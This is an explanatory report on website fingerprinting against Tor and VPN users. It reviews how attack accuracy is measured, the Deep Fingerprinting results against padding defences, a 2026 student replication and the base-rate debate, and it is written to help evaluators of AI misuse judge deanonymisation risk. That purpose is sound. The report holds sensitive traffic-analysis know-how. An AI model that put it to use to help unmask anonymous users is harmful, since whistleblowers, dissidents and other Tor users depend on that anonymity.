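# Website fingerprinting against Tor and VPN traffic: what measured accuracy says about AI-enabled deanonymisation

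## What website fingerprinting is and how its success is measured

Website fingerprinting uses the size, direction and timing of a person's encrypted packets to try to identify which website or page they are visiting. Without decrypting anything, an observer records the traffic between the person and the network and compares its pattern with patterns recorded earlier from known sites. Early work studied ordinary encrypted web connections and virtual private networks (VPNs). *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first attempt against Tor, a free anonymity network, had limited accuracy but showed that the attack was possible. Researchers have since focused mainly on Tor. Estimates of its daily users range from two million to eight million.

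Website fingerprinting now also concerns people who test AI systems. Misuse evaluations test how much an AI system could help someone cause harm, including through deanonymisation, which means identifying a person who has taken steps to stay anonymous. To score an AI system's help with traffic analysis, an evaluator has to judge how much damage that help could do. The most visible number is the accuracy reported in published research, which is often above 95%. How much weight an evaluator should give it depends on what it is a percentage of and who can observe the traffic.

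### Who knows what in Tor and in a VPN

Tor sends a user's traffic through a chain of three volunteer-run relays. The operator of the first, the guard relay, can see the user's internet address but not the destination. The middle relay passes data along. The last, the exit relay, connects to the website, so its operator can see the destination's domain but not the user. The user's software wraps the data in layers of encryption and each relay removes one, so no single operator can link the user to the site. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) points out that when the connection to the site is encrypted, the exit operator learns the domain but not which of its pages the user opened.

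A VPN sends a customer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server run by one operator, where Tor uses three, and the traffic goes out to the internet from there. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson wrote in *Tor*, the 2004 paper that set out the network's design, that such single-server arrangements are easy to analyse but require users to trust the operator. A VPN provider can see who its customer is and where the traffic goes. As Oregon State University's *Anonymous Routing* explains, the customer had to place that same trust in an internet provider before signing up. Somebody who uses one VPN at home, at work and in a coffee shop may give it a fuller record than any one internet provider had.

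A VPN provider hardly needs fingerprinting, because it forwards the traffic and can read the destination directly. The observers who would need it are those outside the tunnel.

### What encryption leaves visible

To load a web page, a browser requests the page itself, then the images, scripts and style files the page uses, and servers answer each request. A crowded news front page may need dozens of requests and draw long bursts of data in reply, while a page of plain text needs only a handful. Encryption hides the contents of this traffic, but someone watching the connection can still count the packets and see when each one passes and in which direction.

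Researchers call the resulting record a trace. Cui and colleagues write it as a list of pairs, *w* = [(*t*₁, *d*₁), …, (*t*ₙ, *d*ₙ)], where *t* is the time a packet passes and *d* is +1 if the packet leaves the user and −1 if it arrives. The list omits packet size because Tor packs all data into cells of about 512 bytes, so the size of a single cell reveals little. An analyst can still use direction and timing, and anything derived from them, such as the length and order of bursts.

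Tor could in principle hide the pattern by sending dummy data or delaying packets, but dummy data uses bandwidth and delay slows browsing. Dingledine and colleagues considered such measures in 2004 and left them out pending a proven and convenient design. *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* (Perry, 2023, since revised), a Tor Project document, still lists the weakness as "Unfixed".

Anyone on the path between the user and the guard relay can record a trace. This includes whoever runs the local wifi or mobile access point, the internet provider, the operators of routers and exchange points further along, and the guard relay's operator. They can all see the user's IP address, so if they guess the website correctly, they can link the user to it, which Tor is designed to prevent.

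An internet provider sees a single encrypted connection to the guard, in which the traffic of several open tabs may be mixed. The guard's operator can see the number attached to each circuit (a path through three relays), and Tor Browser opens a separate circuit for each site in the address bar. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, stress that the operator can therefore separate simultaneous page loads by circuit number, whereas an internet provider would have to work out which traffic belongs to which page. A Tor client also keeps the same small set of guards for months, so a hostile guard can observe the same person for a long time. However, a guard operator sees only those users whose software happens to choose that relay, while an internet provider sees all its own customers from the start.

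### Training, then labelling

The attack is a classification task with two stages. In the first, the observer picks a set of sites to detect (the monitored sites) and gathers traces of visits to them, each labelled with the site visited. A machine-learning program, the classifier, learns which patterns in the traces go with which site. In the second stage, the observer runs the classifier on unlabelled traces from real users, and it labels each one as a visit to a particular monitored site or to some other site.

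Labels for the first stage are hard to obtain because an observer on the user's side of Tor cannot see which sites strangers are visiting. Researchers have therefore mostly generated their own examples with automated browsers, and tested their classifiers on more of the same. This synthetic traffic is tidier than real traffic. Cherubin and colleagues note that the automated browsers usually run with one fixed configuration and load one page at a time, and that most studies had them fetch only the homepages of popular sites, although nobody knows how closely this resembles what Tor users do.

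Fingerprinting is easy to confuse with end-to-end correlation, which compares the traffic entering Tor with the traffic leaving it to find two flows that match in timing and volume. Correlation requires no library of known sites, but the adversary must observe both ends. Under Tor's original assumptions, as Perry sets them out, an adversary who watches a fraction *c*/*n* of the network's entry and exit capacity can expect to link (*c*/*n*)² of the traffic, so watching a tenth of the capacity would link about 1% of the traffic. Dingledine and colleagues said that Tor does not claim to solve this problem. Fingerprinting needs only one observation point because it guesses the site statistically instead of matching two flows.

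Protocol detection establishes only that somebody is using Tor or a VPN, not what they do with it. Tor's 2004 design did not try to hide who is connected to the network, and the addresses of most Tor relays are public, so an internet provider can usually recognise the connection by looking up the address. A detector that spots Tor traffic 99% of the time does not show which sites anyone visits, so its score is not comparable with a fingerprinting result.

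### Accuracy in the closed world and the open world

Researchers test fingerprinting in two settings. In a closed world, users visit only monitored sites, and the classifier must identify which one. In an open world, they may also visit any other site, and the classifier must reject those visits.

*Deep Fingerprinting* (2018), one of the best-known laboratory studies, defines closed-world accuracy as the number of correctly classified traces divided by the total number of traces. A teaching page from Karlstad University gives an example in which the user visits one of ten pages and the classifier picks the right one about 95% of the time, far better than the 10% expected from blind guessing. But the classifier only had to choose among ten known pages, and the example includes no visits to other pages that could have triggered a false alarm.

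The assumption that a user visits only sites on a known list is sometimes plausible. *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* acknowledges that an observer with side information may already have narrowed the possibilities to a short list, and that there are fairly few sites hosted inside Tor itself. The assumption fails for general browsing because almost everything people visit is off the list.

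Open-world results therefore need more than one number. Perry works through a case in which an observer looks for visits to a single site among a million page visits. The counts, slightly rounded, are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visits to the monitored site | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Visits to all other sites | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

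Four measures come out of the table:

- **Base rate** is the share of all visits that go to monitored sites: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- **Recall**, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of monitored visits that the classifier correctly identifies: 90 in 100, or 90%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of unmonitored visits that it wrongly flags: 1,000 in 999,900, or about 0.1%.
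- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct: 90 in 1,090, or 8.3%.

When people who never visited a site outnumber its visitors ten thousand to one, about eleven in twelve alarms from a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate are false. Recall is measured over the visitors and the false-positive rate over the non-visitors, and 0.1% of the larger group is far more people than 90% of the smaller one.

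Under the closed-world definition of accuracy, the classifier in the same table scores 99.9%, because it gets 998,990 of a million visits right. A program that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. Accuracy in this sense is nearly worthless in an open world with a low base rate, so researchers report precision and recall there instead. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) likewise treats the true-positive rate as a sound measure of accuracy in the closed world but only a partial one in the open world, because it leaves out precision. Some headlines give an accuracy figure without specifying which definition was used.

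A classifier's precision also depends on what share of visits go to the monitored site. If half of the million visits had gone there, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 450,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones, for a precision of 99.9%. Wang argues that earlier studies implicitly assumed that users spend half their browsing on monitored sites, because they calculated precision directly from test data that often had about as many monitored visits as unmonitored ones. He proposes r-precision, which is calculated for an explicitly stated ratio of unmonitored to monitored visits.

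Raising precision usually lowers recall. An observer can set the classifier to report only its most confident matches, which reduces false alarms but misses more real visits, while a looser threshold has the opposite effect. *RegulaTor* (2020), a paper on defences, treats precision as much more useful than recall for measuring a realistic attack, because false positives can easily outnumber true ones. A single percentage from an open-world test may reflect only one of many possible thresholds.

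When the list holds several sites, a classifier may label a visit to one monitored site as a visit to another. Wang calls these errors wrong positives and counts them separately from false positives, because their number does not grow with the amount of unmonitored traffic. Karlstad University's page counts the two together. False-positive rates from different studies may therefore measure slightly different things, and anyone comparing them needs to check the definitions first.

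Even a well-defined accuracy figure covers only one part of an attack. Perry separates signal accuracy, meaning the error rates once the observer is in position and can see the traffic, from the probabilities that the observer gets into position, that the target does the revealing thing at all, and that the whole attempt succeeds. Fingerprinting studies measure signal accuracy and mostly take the rest as given. Signal accuracy can be much higher than the overall probability of success. If a guard operator's relay carried 1% of all visits to a monitored site, an attack with 90% recall would catch only 0.9% of them. An internet provider watching a particular customer is already in position, so its chance of success isn't reduced in this way.

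## Deep Fingerprinting, 2018: the laboratory result above 98%

Payap Sirinam and three colleagues reported 98.3% accuracy in *Deep Fingerprinting*, one of the best-known figures in the field. Nine years earlier, the first classifier tried on Tor traffic was 3% accurate. Most of the improvement came before neural networks, which added only about one percentage point on ordinary Tor traffic but made a much larger difference on traffic that a defence had disguised.

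### From hand-made features to learned ones

A feature is a number calculated from a trace, such as the count of incoming packets. Dominik Herrmann and colleagues based the 2009 classifier on packet lengths, which Tor's fixed-size cells mostly hide. In 2011 Andriy Panchenko and colleagues used new features to raise accuracy on the same 775 sites to 55%. By 2016 several methods had exceeded 90% accuracy, though on sets of only about 100 sites.

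Researchers chose all these features by hand, from what they knew of how Tor and web browsers behave. *Automated Website Fingerprinting through Deep Learning* (Rimmer, Preuveneers and colleagues, 2017) describes the three leading methods of the time. One used more than 3,000 features and another used 175. The third, CUMUL, kept a running total that rose with each outgoing packet and fell with each incoming one, and compared the shapes of the resulting curves. If a defence hides the features that a hand-designed method uses, the method stops working until somebody thinks of better ones.

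A neural network learns its own features from the raw sequence of packets, so a defender has no fixed list of features to hide. But it needs many examples to do this. Rimmer and colleagues gathered more than three million traces, then the largest collection in the field, and tried three kinds of network on them. The best scored just over 96% on 100 sites and 94% on 900.

The networks roughly matched the hand-made methods, which had taken experts years to develop, but did not yet clearly beat them. They did so without an expert choosing the features. On the same 100 sites, CUMUL, one of the hand-made methods, reached 97.7%, slightly more than any of the networks. On 900 sites it reached 92.7%, but it was trained on far fewer traces because training on more was too slow.

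### How a convolutional network finds patterns

Sirinam and colleagues used a convolutional network, a design that had become standard for image recognition. They kept only the sequence of packet directions from each trace (+1 for outgoing, −1 for incoming) and discarded the timing. In early trials, adding packet sizes made no noticeable difference.

The network's basic component is a filter, a short row of weights that slides along the trace. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the direction of the corresponding packet (+1 for outgoing, −1 for incoming) and adds up the results. A filter with the weights (+1, −1, −1, −1) scores 4 over one outgoing packet followed by three incoming ones, 2 over four incoming packets, and −4 over one incoming packet followed by three outgoing ones. High scores therefore mark the places where a short request is followed by a longer reply.

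Training sets the weights of a real filter by adjusting them over many labelled traces so that the network makes fewer mistakes. A network has many filters, and each can end up detecting a different pattern. A step called pooling then keeps only the highest score in each stretch of the trace, so a pattern that appears a few packets early or late can still be detected. Further filters work on those scores to detect larger patterns, such as a series of short replies followed by a long burst. The last layers convert the results into a probability for each site on the list.

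Sirinam and colleagues explain that their classifier can find a revealing fragment anywhere in a trace, just as an image network can recognise a dog anywhere in a picture. The learned features are hard for researchers to interpret. Rimmer and colleagues point out that defenders can no longer target particular features and have to find ways to make the network misclassify traces.

### The results on undefended traffic

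For the closed-world test, Sirinam and colleagues had an automated Tor Browser load the homepages of popular sites repeatedly, and kept 95 sites with 1,000 traces each. The classifier named the right site 98.3% of the time. On the same data, CUMUL scored 97.3%, and the other methods with hand-designed features scored about 95%. The older methods did two to four points better than in their original tests because they had more examples to train on, so part of the apparent progress between papers came from larger datasets.

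For the open-world test, the team added single visits to about 40,000 other popular sites. They trained the classifier on half of these visits and tested it on the other half, so none of the unmonitored sites in the test had appeared in training. With the threshold set to limit false alarms, precision was 0.99 and recall 0.94. The classifier correctly flagged roughly 8,930 of 9,500 monitored visits and wrongly flagged about 80 of 20,000 unmonitored ones, so about 99% of its 9,010 alarms were correct. That precision depends on the mix of visits in the test, nearly a third of which went to monitored sites.

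The open-world score counts a monitored visit as correct if the classifier assigns it to any of the 95 monitored sites, even the wrong one. A positive result therefore indicates only that the person visited one of those sites, and identifying which one is a further step with its own errors.

Rimmer and colleagues got a weaker open-world result from a different design. They trained their networks without unmonitored examples to see how well each could recognise unfamiliar traffic. They then tested on equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits. At their best low-alarm setting, they detected about 71% of monitored visits and wrongly flagged 3.4% of unmonitored visits. The gap between the two papers' results reflects the difference in design as well as the quality of the classifiers.

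### What happened to the defences

In 2018 two defences looked cheap enough for Tor to adopt. WTF-PAD looks for unusually long gaps between packets and fills them with dummy packets that imitate an ordinary burst, without delaying real data. Walkie-Talkie makes the browser and the server take turns sending, then pads the bursts so that visits to two different sites produce the same sequence. Sirinam and colleagues tested both in the closed world, and retrained each classifier on defended traffic first:

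| Classifier | No defence | WTF-PAD | Walkie-Talkie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 98.3% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| CUMUL (hand-made features) | 97.3% | 60.3% | 38.4% |
| k-fingerprinting (hand-made features) | 95.5% | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| Rimmer and colleagues' convolutional network | 94.9% | 60.8% | 45.8% |

Without a defence the new classifier leads CUMUL by one point. Under WTF-PAD it leads by thirty.

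*Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (Juarez, Imani and colleagues, 2015) introduced WTF-PAD and reported that it cut the accuracy of the best attack of its day from 91% to 20%. Four researchers, three of whom had helped design it, then broke it. They explain that the padding disturbs some patterns in a trace but leaves others almost intact, and a convolutional network can use whatever remains. More training data also helped. The older k-fingerprinting method reached 69% in their tests, whereas its inventors had measured 30% against a similar defence. WTF-PAD was more effective in the open world, where precision stayed at 0.96 but recall fell to 0.68, so the observer missed about a third of the monitored visits.

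Pulls (2020) writes in *Towards Effective and Efficient Padding Machines for Tor* that WTF-PAD inspired the framework Tor later added for sending dummy traffic. He tested his own padding design against Deep Fingerprinting, and it protected better than WTF-PAD with less overhead.

Walkie-Talkie held the classifier to 49.7% accuracy, but that figure can make the defence look stronger than it is. Wang and Goldberg (2017), in *Walkie-Talkie*, had claimed that no fingerprinting attack could defeat it. If two sites produce identical sequences, the observer can only guess between them, so accuracy cannot go much above 50%. When Sirinam and colleagues allowed the classifier two guesses, one was right 98.4% of the time. It had narrowed 95 sites down to two, and an observer who knew which languages the user reads might be able to rule one out. The defence also slows page loading by about a third and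 needs an up-to-date database of site patterns, which somebody would have to maintain and send to every user.

### A student replication in 2026

The 2018 team published their code and a dataset, so other people can check the result. Four Stanford students did so in 2026 in *Reproducing Deep Fingerprinting* (Fung, Swisher and colleagues). They rebuilt the classifier from its published description, ran it on the public traces and got 96.1% accuracy on traffic without a defence. They attributed the two-point shortfall to software versions and chance.

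The students also tested their classifier against two newer defences. RegulaTor sends downloads in standard surges that start fast and tail off at a set rate, which hides the size and shape of the real bursts. BRO adds a cluster of dummy packets at a random point in the trace, without delaying any traffic. The classifier still scored 81.8% against RegulaTor and 74.1% against BRO, and the students concluded that low-overhead defences do not yet defeat the attack.

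The students' figure of 81.8% for RegulaTor is doubtful. James Holland and Nicholas Hopper, who designed the defence, reported in *RegulaTor* that it held Deep Fingerprinting to between 19.6% and 23.3% on the same public dataset. Designers have reasons to test their own work leniently, but the students' results are also higher than those of Sirinam and colleagues for two old defences that send traffic at a constant rate: 31.7% compared with 12.6% for BuFLO, and 26.1% compared with 11.8% for Tamaraw. Most likely, the students' simulated versions of several defences protected less than the originals. If so, the 81.8% is weak evidence about RegulaTor itself.

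The difficulty with BRO is its low undefended baseline. McGuan, Yu and Suh (2024), in *Practical and lightweight defense against website fingerprinting*, tested it on their own collection of 100 sites with 1,000 traces each. Deep Fingerprinting reached only 72.2% there with no defence, and 52.7% or 43.0% under BRO, depending on how much padding they allowed. The replication therefore scored higher against BRO than McGuan and colleagues did with the same classifier on undefended traffic. Older methods also did badly on the new traces, with CUMUL at 62.5%. McGuan and colleagues suspect the cause is their recording method, which logged cells inside the Tor software, whereas earlier teams had reconstructed them from captured packets. Their collection was about as large as the 2018 one and was also recorded with an automated browser, but Deep Fingerprinting's undefended result was 26 points lower.

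Something similar happened when the students recorded traffic themselves. In March 2026 they collected about 90,000 usable traces from 95 popular sites. The classifier's accuracy was 37% at first. They then found they had counted network packets where the original work counted Tor cells, a mistake that all three collection efforts in their group had made independently. Correcting it raised accuracy to 48.0%, which is far better than the 1% expected from guessing but half of what they had achieved on the public data. Their traces were much shorter than the old ones, and their cell counts were still approximate, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from changes in the web and how much from their own recording.

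A classifier trained on the public traces and tested on the new ones got 1.2% right, and the reverse test gave 1.4%. Fung and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier learns the peculiarities of one dataset instead of lasting fingerprints. The result probably overstates that problem, because websites were redesigned in the years between the two collections. The students also do not explain how they matched the two lists of 95 sites, and mismatched labels alone would produce chance-level accuracy.

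The replication shows that a student team can reproduce the benchmark from public materials. Training the original classifier took Sirinam and colleagues about an hour on one consumer graphics card. Getting comparable accuracy on newly recorded traffic is much harder, and a single accuracy figure hides this difference, which matters when judging how much an AI system could help. The students used language models to help them understand the 2018 paper, and they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for routine programming. They did not try the work without these tools, so the project does not measure how much the tools helped.

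### The conditions behind the figures

The 2018 experiments all used much the same conditions. An automated browser loaded one page at a time, and the researchers knew where each page load began and ended. They had chosen the sites, and the training traces were recent and came from the same set-up as the test traces. Marc Juarez, who worked on WTF-PAD and both of the neural-network papers, had co-written a critique of several of these assumptions in 2014. Later researchers largely kept the assumptions so they could compare their results with earlier ones.

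Real people scroll, click, abandon slow pages and open several at once, and an observer cannot control this. Sirinam and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic from their automated browser lacked this behaviour. They explain that nobody has good data on how Tor users browse, because Tor avoids collecting statistics on them to protect their privacy.

An observer also cannot count on receiving one page at a time. An internet provider has to separate simultaneous page loads before classifying any of them. Even a guard relay's operator, who can sort traffic by circuit, may see two pages from the same site overlap on one circuit. Both 2018 teams assumed that the page loads had already been separated.

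The start and end of a page load are also uncertain in real traffic, which is continuous, whereas each laboratory recording contains a single visit. Cui and colleagues note that even measuring the length of a trace requires finding its boundaries, which researchers often have to estimate from pauses. But a slow page can pause partway through loading, and a quick reader may leave no pause between two pages.

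Sirinam and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy fell markedly once the training data was 10 to 14 days old. When Rimmer and colleagues tested their networks on traces recorded eight weeks after training, the networks' accuracy had dropped by 17 to 29 percentage points and CUMUL's by 31. A large organisation could pay to keep collecting new examples. Collection on the 2018 scale kept several machines busy for days, so someone with a single computer would have to watch fewer sites or accept stale data.

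Matching the user's circumstances is harder than keeping the data recent. Holland and Hopper note that studies assume the attacker can reproduce the user's browser version, operating system, hardware and location, among other things. A guard operator or internet provider could guess some of these but would rarely know them all. If the user had switched on a defence, the attacker would also need to know which one, because the classifiers that scored highly against WTF-PAD were trained on WTF-PAD traffic.

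An observer can choose which sites to monitor, but not which pages people visit on them. The 2018 teams tested only homepages, while people also follow links to inner pages. The teams also discarded visits that ended in an error or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a site shows to check that a visitor is human, and Tor users encounter both. Most importantly, an observer can't control what everyone else does on the network. The Tor Project's *New low cost traffic analysis attacks and mitigations* attributes the limited success of practical attacks on live Tor to "the sheer quantity and variety" of the traffic it carries, and a test set of 20,000 popular homepages contains only a small part of that variety.

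## The base-rate objection and the precision of an alarm

By 2013 two research teams had reported classifiers with success rates above 90% on sets of 100 pages. Mike Perry, a Tor developer, thought the field was neglecting false alarms. In the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*, he worked out what would happen if an authority ran such a classifier on everybody's traffic.

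He assumed a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which he considered typical of published papers. At that rate, someone who never visits the target page has a 99.8% chance of loading a page without a false alarm, and a 0.998<sup>*N*</sup> chance of loading *N* pages without one. The classifier would wrongly flag 18% of such users at least once after 100 page loads, and 86.5% after 1,000.

Perry also considered a censor that blocks whatever the classifier flags. Suppose one page load in 1,000 goes to a banned page, recall is 60% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%. Then 100,000 page loads produce 60 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so roughly nine in ten blocked page loads are for pages that aren't banned.

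He added that these errors are not random. If an innocent page's traffic closely resembles the target's, the classifier will make the same mistake every time somebody loads that page. His first calculation, however, treats every page load as independent, even though people return to the same pages. If a user's 1,000 page loads are ten visits to each of 100 pages, and a look-alike page sets off the alarm every time, the classifier wrongly flags 18% of users instead of 86.5%, but it flags each of them about 11 times on average. The total number of false alarms stays the same, but fewer people are affected.

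Perry concluded that false positives ruin the attack unless their rate is far below one in a million. Tao Wang, whose work Perry had criticised, replied in the comments on the Tor Project post that this number has no special importance. The rate an observer can tolerate depends on how rare the monitored visits are.

### The 2014 experiments

Perry's figures were hypothetical. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) tested the objection with recorded Tor traffic. Their imagined observer monitored the homepages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter. They trained a classifier on the 100 most popular sites, then tested it on new visits to those four homepages and on single visits to about 34,500 less popular sites. The classifier was over 90% accurate, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate that settled at about 2.6%.

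They then calculated precision, which they called the Bayesian detection rate, for different base rates. If people were equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, only 0.4% of the alarms would be correct. That assumption badly understates how often people visit Google, so the team used the browsing logs of 80 people whom other researchers had paid to do office-style work. About 3.5% of their page visits went to the four homepages, and at that base rate precision was 53%.

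For four less popular pages, which received 0.5% of visits, Juarez and colleagues report a precision of 0.13%. Their recall and false-positive rate give about 13%, so they probably wrote a proportion as a percentage. Even at 13%, about seven in eight alarms would be false. They also doubt that a real adversary would target popular homepages. A state would more likely look for a page such as a single post on a whistleblower's blog hosted abroad, which few people would visit.

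Some of the false positives arose because a standard classifier has to pick a page from its list, even when the user visited a page that was not in its training data. Juarez and colleagues added a verification step that discards an answer if the classifier's estimated probability is too low. In the largest test, this cut false positives by over 63%, from 647 to 235, without lowering recall. Precision roughly doubled but remained low. The hardest errors to remove were those with a high estimated probability, where a monitored page and an unmonitored one produce overlapping traffic patterns.

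The step lost more correct identifications on pages from real browsing logs. For one of three users whose logs were sampled, it cut false positives from 344 to 32, but also cut correct identifications from 56 to about 27.

### Deriving r-precision

In 2020 Wang put the base rate into the metric itself. Suppose people make *P* visits to monitored sites and *r* × *P* visits to all others. The classifier then raises three kinds of alarm:

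- **Correct alarms** name the right monitored site. There are recall × *P* of them.
- **Wrong positives** name the wrong monitored site. There are wrong-positive rate × *P* of them, where the rate is the share of monitored visits with this error.
- **False positives** come from unmonitored visits. There are false-positive rate × *r* × *P* of them.

Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives precision, and *P* cancels:

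*r*-precision = recall ÷ (recall + wrong-positive rate + *r* × false-positive rate)

Only the false-positive rate is multiplied by *r*, so counting wrong positives (confusion between monitored pages) as false positives can make precision look much worse than it is. *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale*, a 2016 paper by Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues, reports a false-positive rate of 9.6% with wrong positives included and 2.0% without them, on the same data. The paper's monitored list contained several near-duplicates, such as two national versions of Yahoo.

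As an illustration, take a classifier with a recall of 0.94, a false-positive rate of 0.5% and no wrong positives. For every 1,000 monitored visits it produces these alarms:

| *r* (unmonitored visits per monitored visit) | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 940 | 50 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 940 | 500 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 940 | 5,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 940 | 50,000 | 0.02 |

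At *r* = 1,000, an internet provider's customers might make 1,000 visits to monitored sites and 1,000,000 visits to other sites. The classifier flags 940 of the monitored visits. It also flags 0.5% of the other visits, which adds 5,000 false alarms. About one in six of the 5,940 alarms is correct.

These error rates are realistic for a good laboratory classifier. Wang got the same recall and false-positive rate when he retested Deep Fingerprinting on 100 popular pages and 80,000 others. Its precision was 0.86 at *r* = 20 and 0.143 at *r* = 1,000, slightly below what the formula gives if there are no wrong positives. None of the six older classifiers he tested exceeded 0.05 at *r* = 1,000. At the easy end of the table, Shadbeh and colleagues have since measured a precision of 0.956 at *r* = 10 against real Tor background traffic.

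### Screening a population and testing a suspicion

The four rows of the table describe the same classifier used in different ways, and a laboratory test can't measure how someone uses it.

To find plausible values of *r*, Wang asked acquaintances to run a program on their ordinary browsing histories, and published results for four of them. When he counted at most one visit per site in each browsing session, *r* was between 14 and 33 for a list of the 100 most popular pages. For 100 pages that various countries had banned, mostly file-sharing and streaming sites, three volunteers had values between 274 and 2,534. The fourth had visited such a page once in more than 54,000 page views. The sample is tiny, and people may browse differently on Tor. Each value of *r* also covers all 100 pages on a list, so *r* for a single page would normally be higher.

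Odds make it easier to separate the classifier's accuracy from the situation it is used in. An alarm with the error rates in the table multiplies the odds that the visit went to a monitored site by 0.94 ÷ 0.005, or 188. Somebody screening a whole population might start from odds of 1 to 1,000, which an alarm raises to 188 to 1,000, or the 16% in the table. An investigator with good evidence that a particular visit went to the site might start from even odds, which the same alarm raises to 188 to 1, or 99.5%.

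However, to get the favourable odds, the investigator also needs to know roughly when the suspect visited the site. A man who reads a banned blog once a week loads hundreds of other pages between visits, so *r* for his traffic may still be close to 1,000.

Targeting may also reduce the error rates themselves, because the observer can train the classifier under conditions like the target's. Juarez and colleagues distinguish this from dragnet surveillance, in which an observer uses one classifier on many people. They judged dragnet surveillance infeasible in most cases with the methods of 2014, partly because their classifier lost accuracy within days. They allowed an exception for a site with an unusually distinctive and stable traffic pattern.

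### Whether a larger web makes precision worse

Panchenko and colleagues collected more than 300,000 pages, including some linked on Twitter and others that people had visited through a Tor exit relay. They trained a separate classifier for each monitored page and steadily increased the number of background pages. Precision was above 0.8 for more than 80% of the monitored pages with 1,000 background pages, but for only 40% with about 112,000. This version of the test favoured the attacker because it left out other pages from the same site.

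"Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale" concluded that fingerprinting a single page does not scale to the whole web. Recognising a website from any of its pages worked better, and precision appeared to level off at a high value.

Wang disputes how such results are read, because adding background pages to a test without adding monitored visits also raises *r*, which by itself lowers precision. When he held *r* at 20 and increased the background from 100 pages to 80,000, one classifier's precision rose from 0.28 to 0.93 because it had more background examples to learn from.

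He is right that the earlier test changed two things at once, but this does not explain all of the decline. Recall also fell, and *r* cannot have caused that because recall depends only on monitored visits. The 2016 classifiers caught over 90% of visits for 60% of the monitored pages with the small background, but for fewer than 5% of the pages with the largest. A classifier that has to separate one page from many similar ones may also reject genuine visits.

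### Stricter thresholds

The most direct reply to the objection is to sound the alarm only when the classifier is very confident. Wang tried several ways of rejecting doubtful matches. The older k-fingerprinting method gave the best result, with precision at *r* = 1,000 rising from 0.024 to at least 0.86. With rejection, it raised no false alarms on 80,000 unmonitored visits, but its recall fell from about 0.9 to about 0.4.

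He gives a lower bound because zero errors in 80,000 visits do not prove that the error rate is zero. The true rate could still be about one in 20,000. At *r* = 1,000 that rate would lower precision only slightly, but at *r* = 10,000 it could make more than half the alarms false. Showing that a classifier works for very rarely visited pages would take a far larger test.

A stricter rule also helps less when pages are similar. Wang tried to pick out 100 Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics from 10,000 other Wikipedia pages. At *r* = 20, the stricter rule raised precision only from 0.09 to 0.28, while recall fell from 0.52 to 0.2. Wikipedia pages share a layout and are mostly small, so their traffic differs little.

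### Repeated observation

A recall of 0.4 may be enough if people keep returning to a site. If each visit is an independent trial, someone who visits five times has a 92% chance of setting off at least one correct alarm. Wang modelled an observer who watches 1,000 page loads per person to identify people who habitually visit monitored pages. With the strict classifier, the observer identified 63% of people who made 0.2% of their visits to such pages and 99% of those who made 1%, without wrongly identifying anyone. With the ordinary classifier, the observer wrongly identified between 25% and 43% of people who never visited monitored pages.

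The independence assumption is doubtful for misses. *k-fingerprinting* (2015), the paper that introduced the older method, reports that when the classifier gets a page wrong once, it usually gets that page wrong again. In one closed-world test of ordinary encrypted browsing, the classifier labelled one page correctly four times and mistook it for one particular other page six times. Someone who visits such a page may escape detection for longer than the average recall implies, while visitors to an easily recognised page are caught sooner.

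The independence assumption matters more for false alarms. Two independent alarms would each multiply the odds by 188, or by about 35,000 together, turning odds of 1 to 1,000 into 35 to 1. If both alarms come from visits to the same look-alike page, the second adds almost no evidence. Perry made this point in his answer to Wang under the Tor Project post, saying that an observer who doesn't know a user's habits learns from repeated matches only that the user often visits some page that matches.

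Look-alikes seem to be common. Panchenko and colleagues tested 1,000 monitored pages against a background of 100,000, and the classifier confused every monitored page with at least eight others. Wang recorded each unmonitored page only once, so his data can't show how often such errors recur. Repeated alarms are therefore good evidence against a momentary fluke, such as a misleading stall in the connection, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that the user regularly visits a page that resembles a monitored one.

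### Outside information

An observer can also reduce *r* before looking at any traffic. In his 2013 comment, Wang imagined a government trying to find the author of a critical blog post among 1,000 people who were using Tor when it appeared. With 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the classifier would probably flag the author and about two others. If the author posted again, a second test would probably clear the other two, unless they were again visiting the pages that the classifier had mistaken for the blog. Perry conceded in the Tor Project comments that knowing the time and having a short list of suspects would substantially weaken the base-rate problem, but he called this a lot of prior information and a narrow case.

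*Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles* (Pulls and Dahlberg, 2020) studies a less demanding kind of outside information. The observer can find out whether anyone visited a monitored site through Tor at the time of the target's trace. If nobody did, the alarm must be false. In the paper's simulations, this check significantly reduced false positives for about half of all website visits. It should help most with obscure sites, because somebody on Tor is nearly always visiting a very popular one. The base-rate objection is also strongest for pages that few people visit.

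Outside information counts as extra evidence only if it is independent of the alarm. If an agency put someone on a suspect list because of a fingerprinting match, it can't then treat the person's place on the list as a reason to believe the match.

### When a state acts on the alarms

Wang wrote that a censor could block a site on Tor with 0.2% collateral damage, meaning that it would interrupt two in every 1,000 innocent page loads. Perry, using a slightly higher error rate, calculated that nine in ten blocked page loads would be innocent. Both figures can be true of the same system, because Wang divided the wrongly blocked page loads by all innocent page loads, while Perry divided them by all blocked page loads. A government that cares only about keeping most traffic flowing might accept such a filter, since an innocent user would see a page fail only occasionally.

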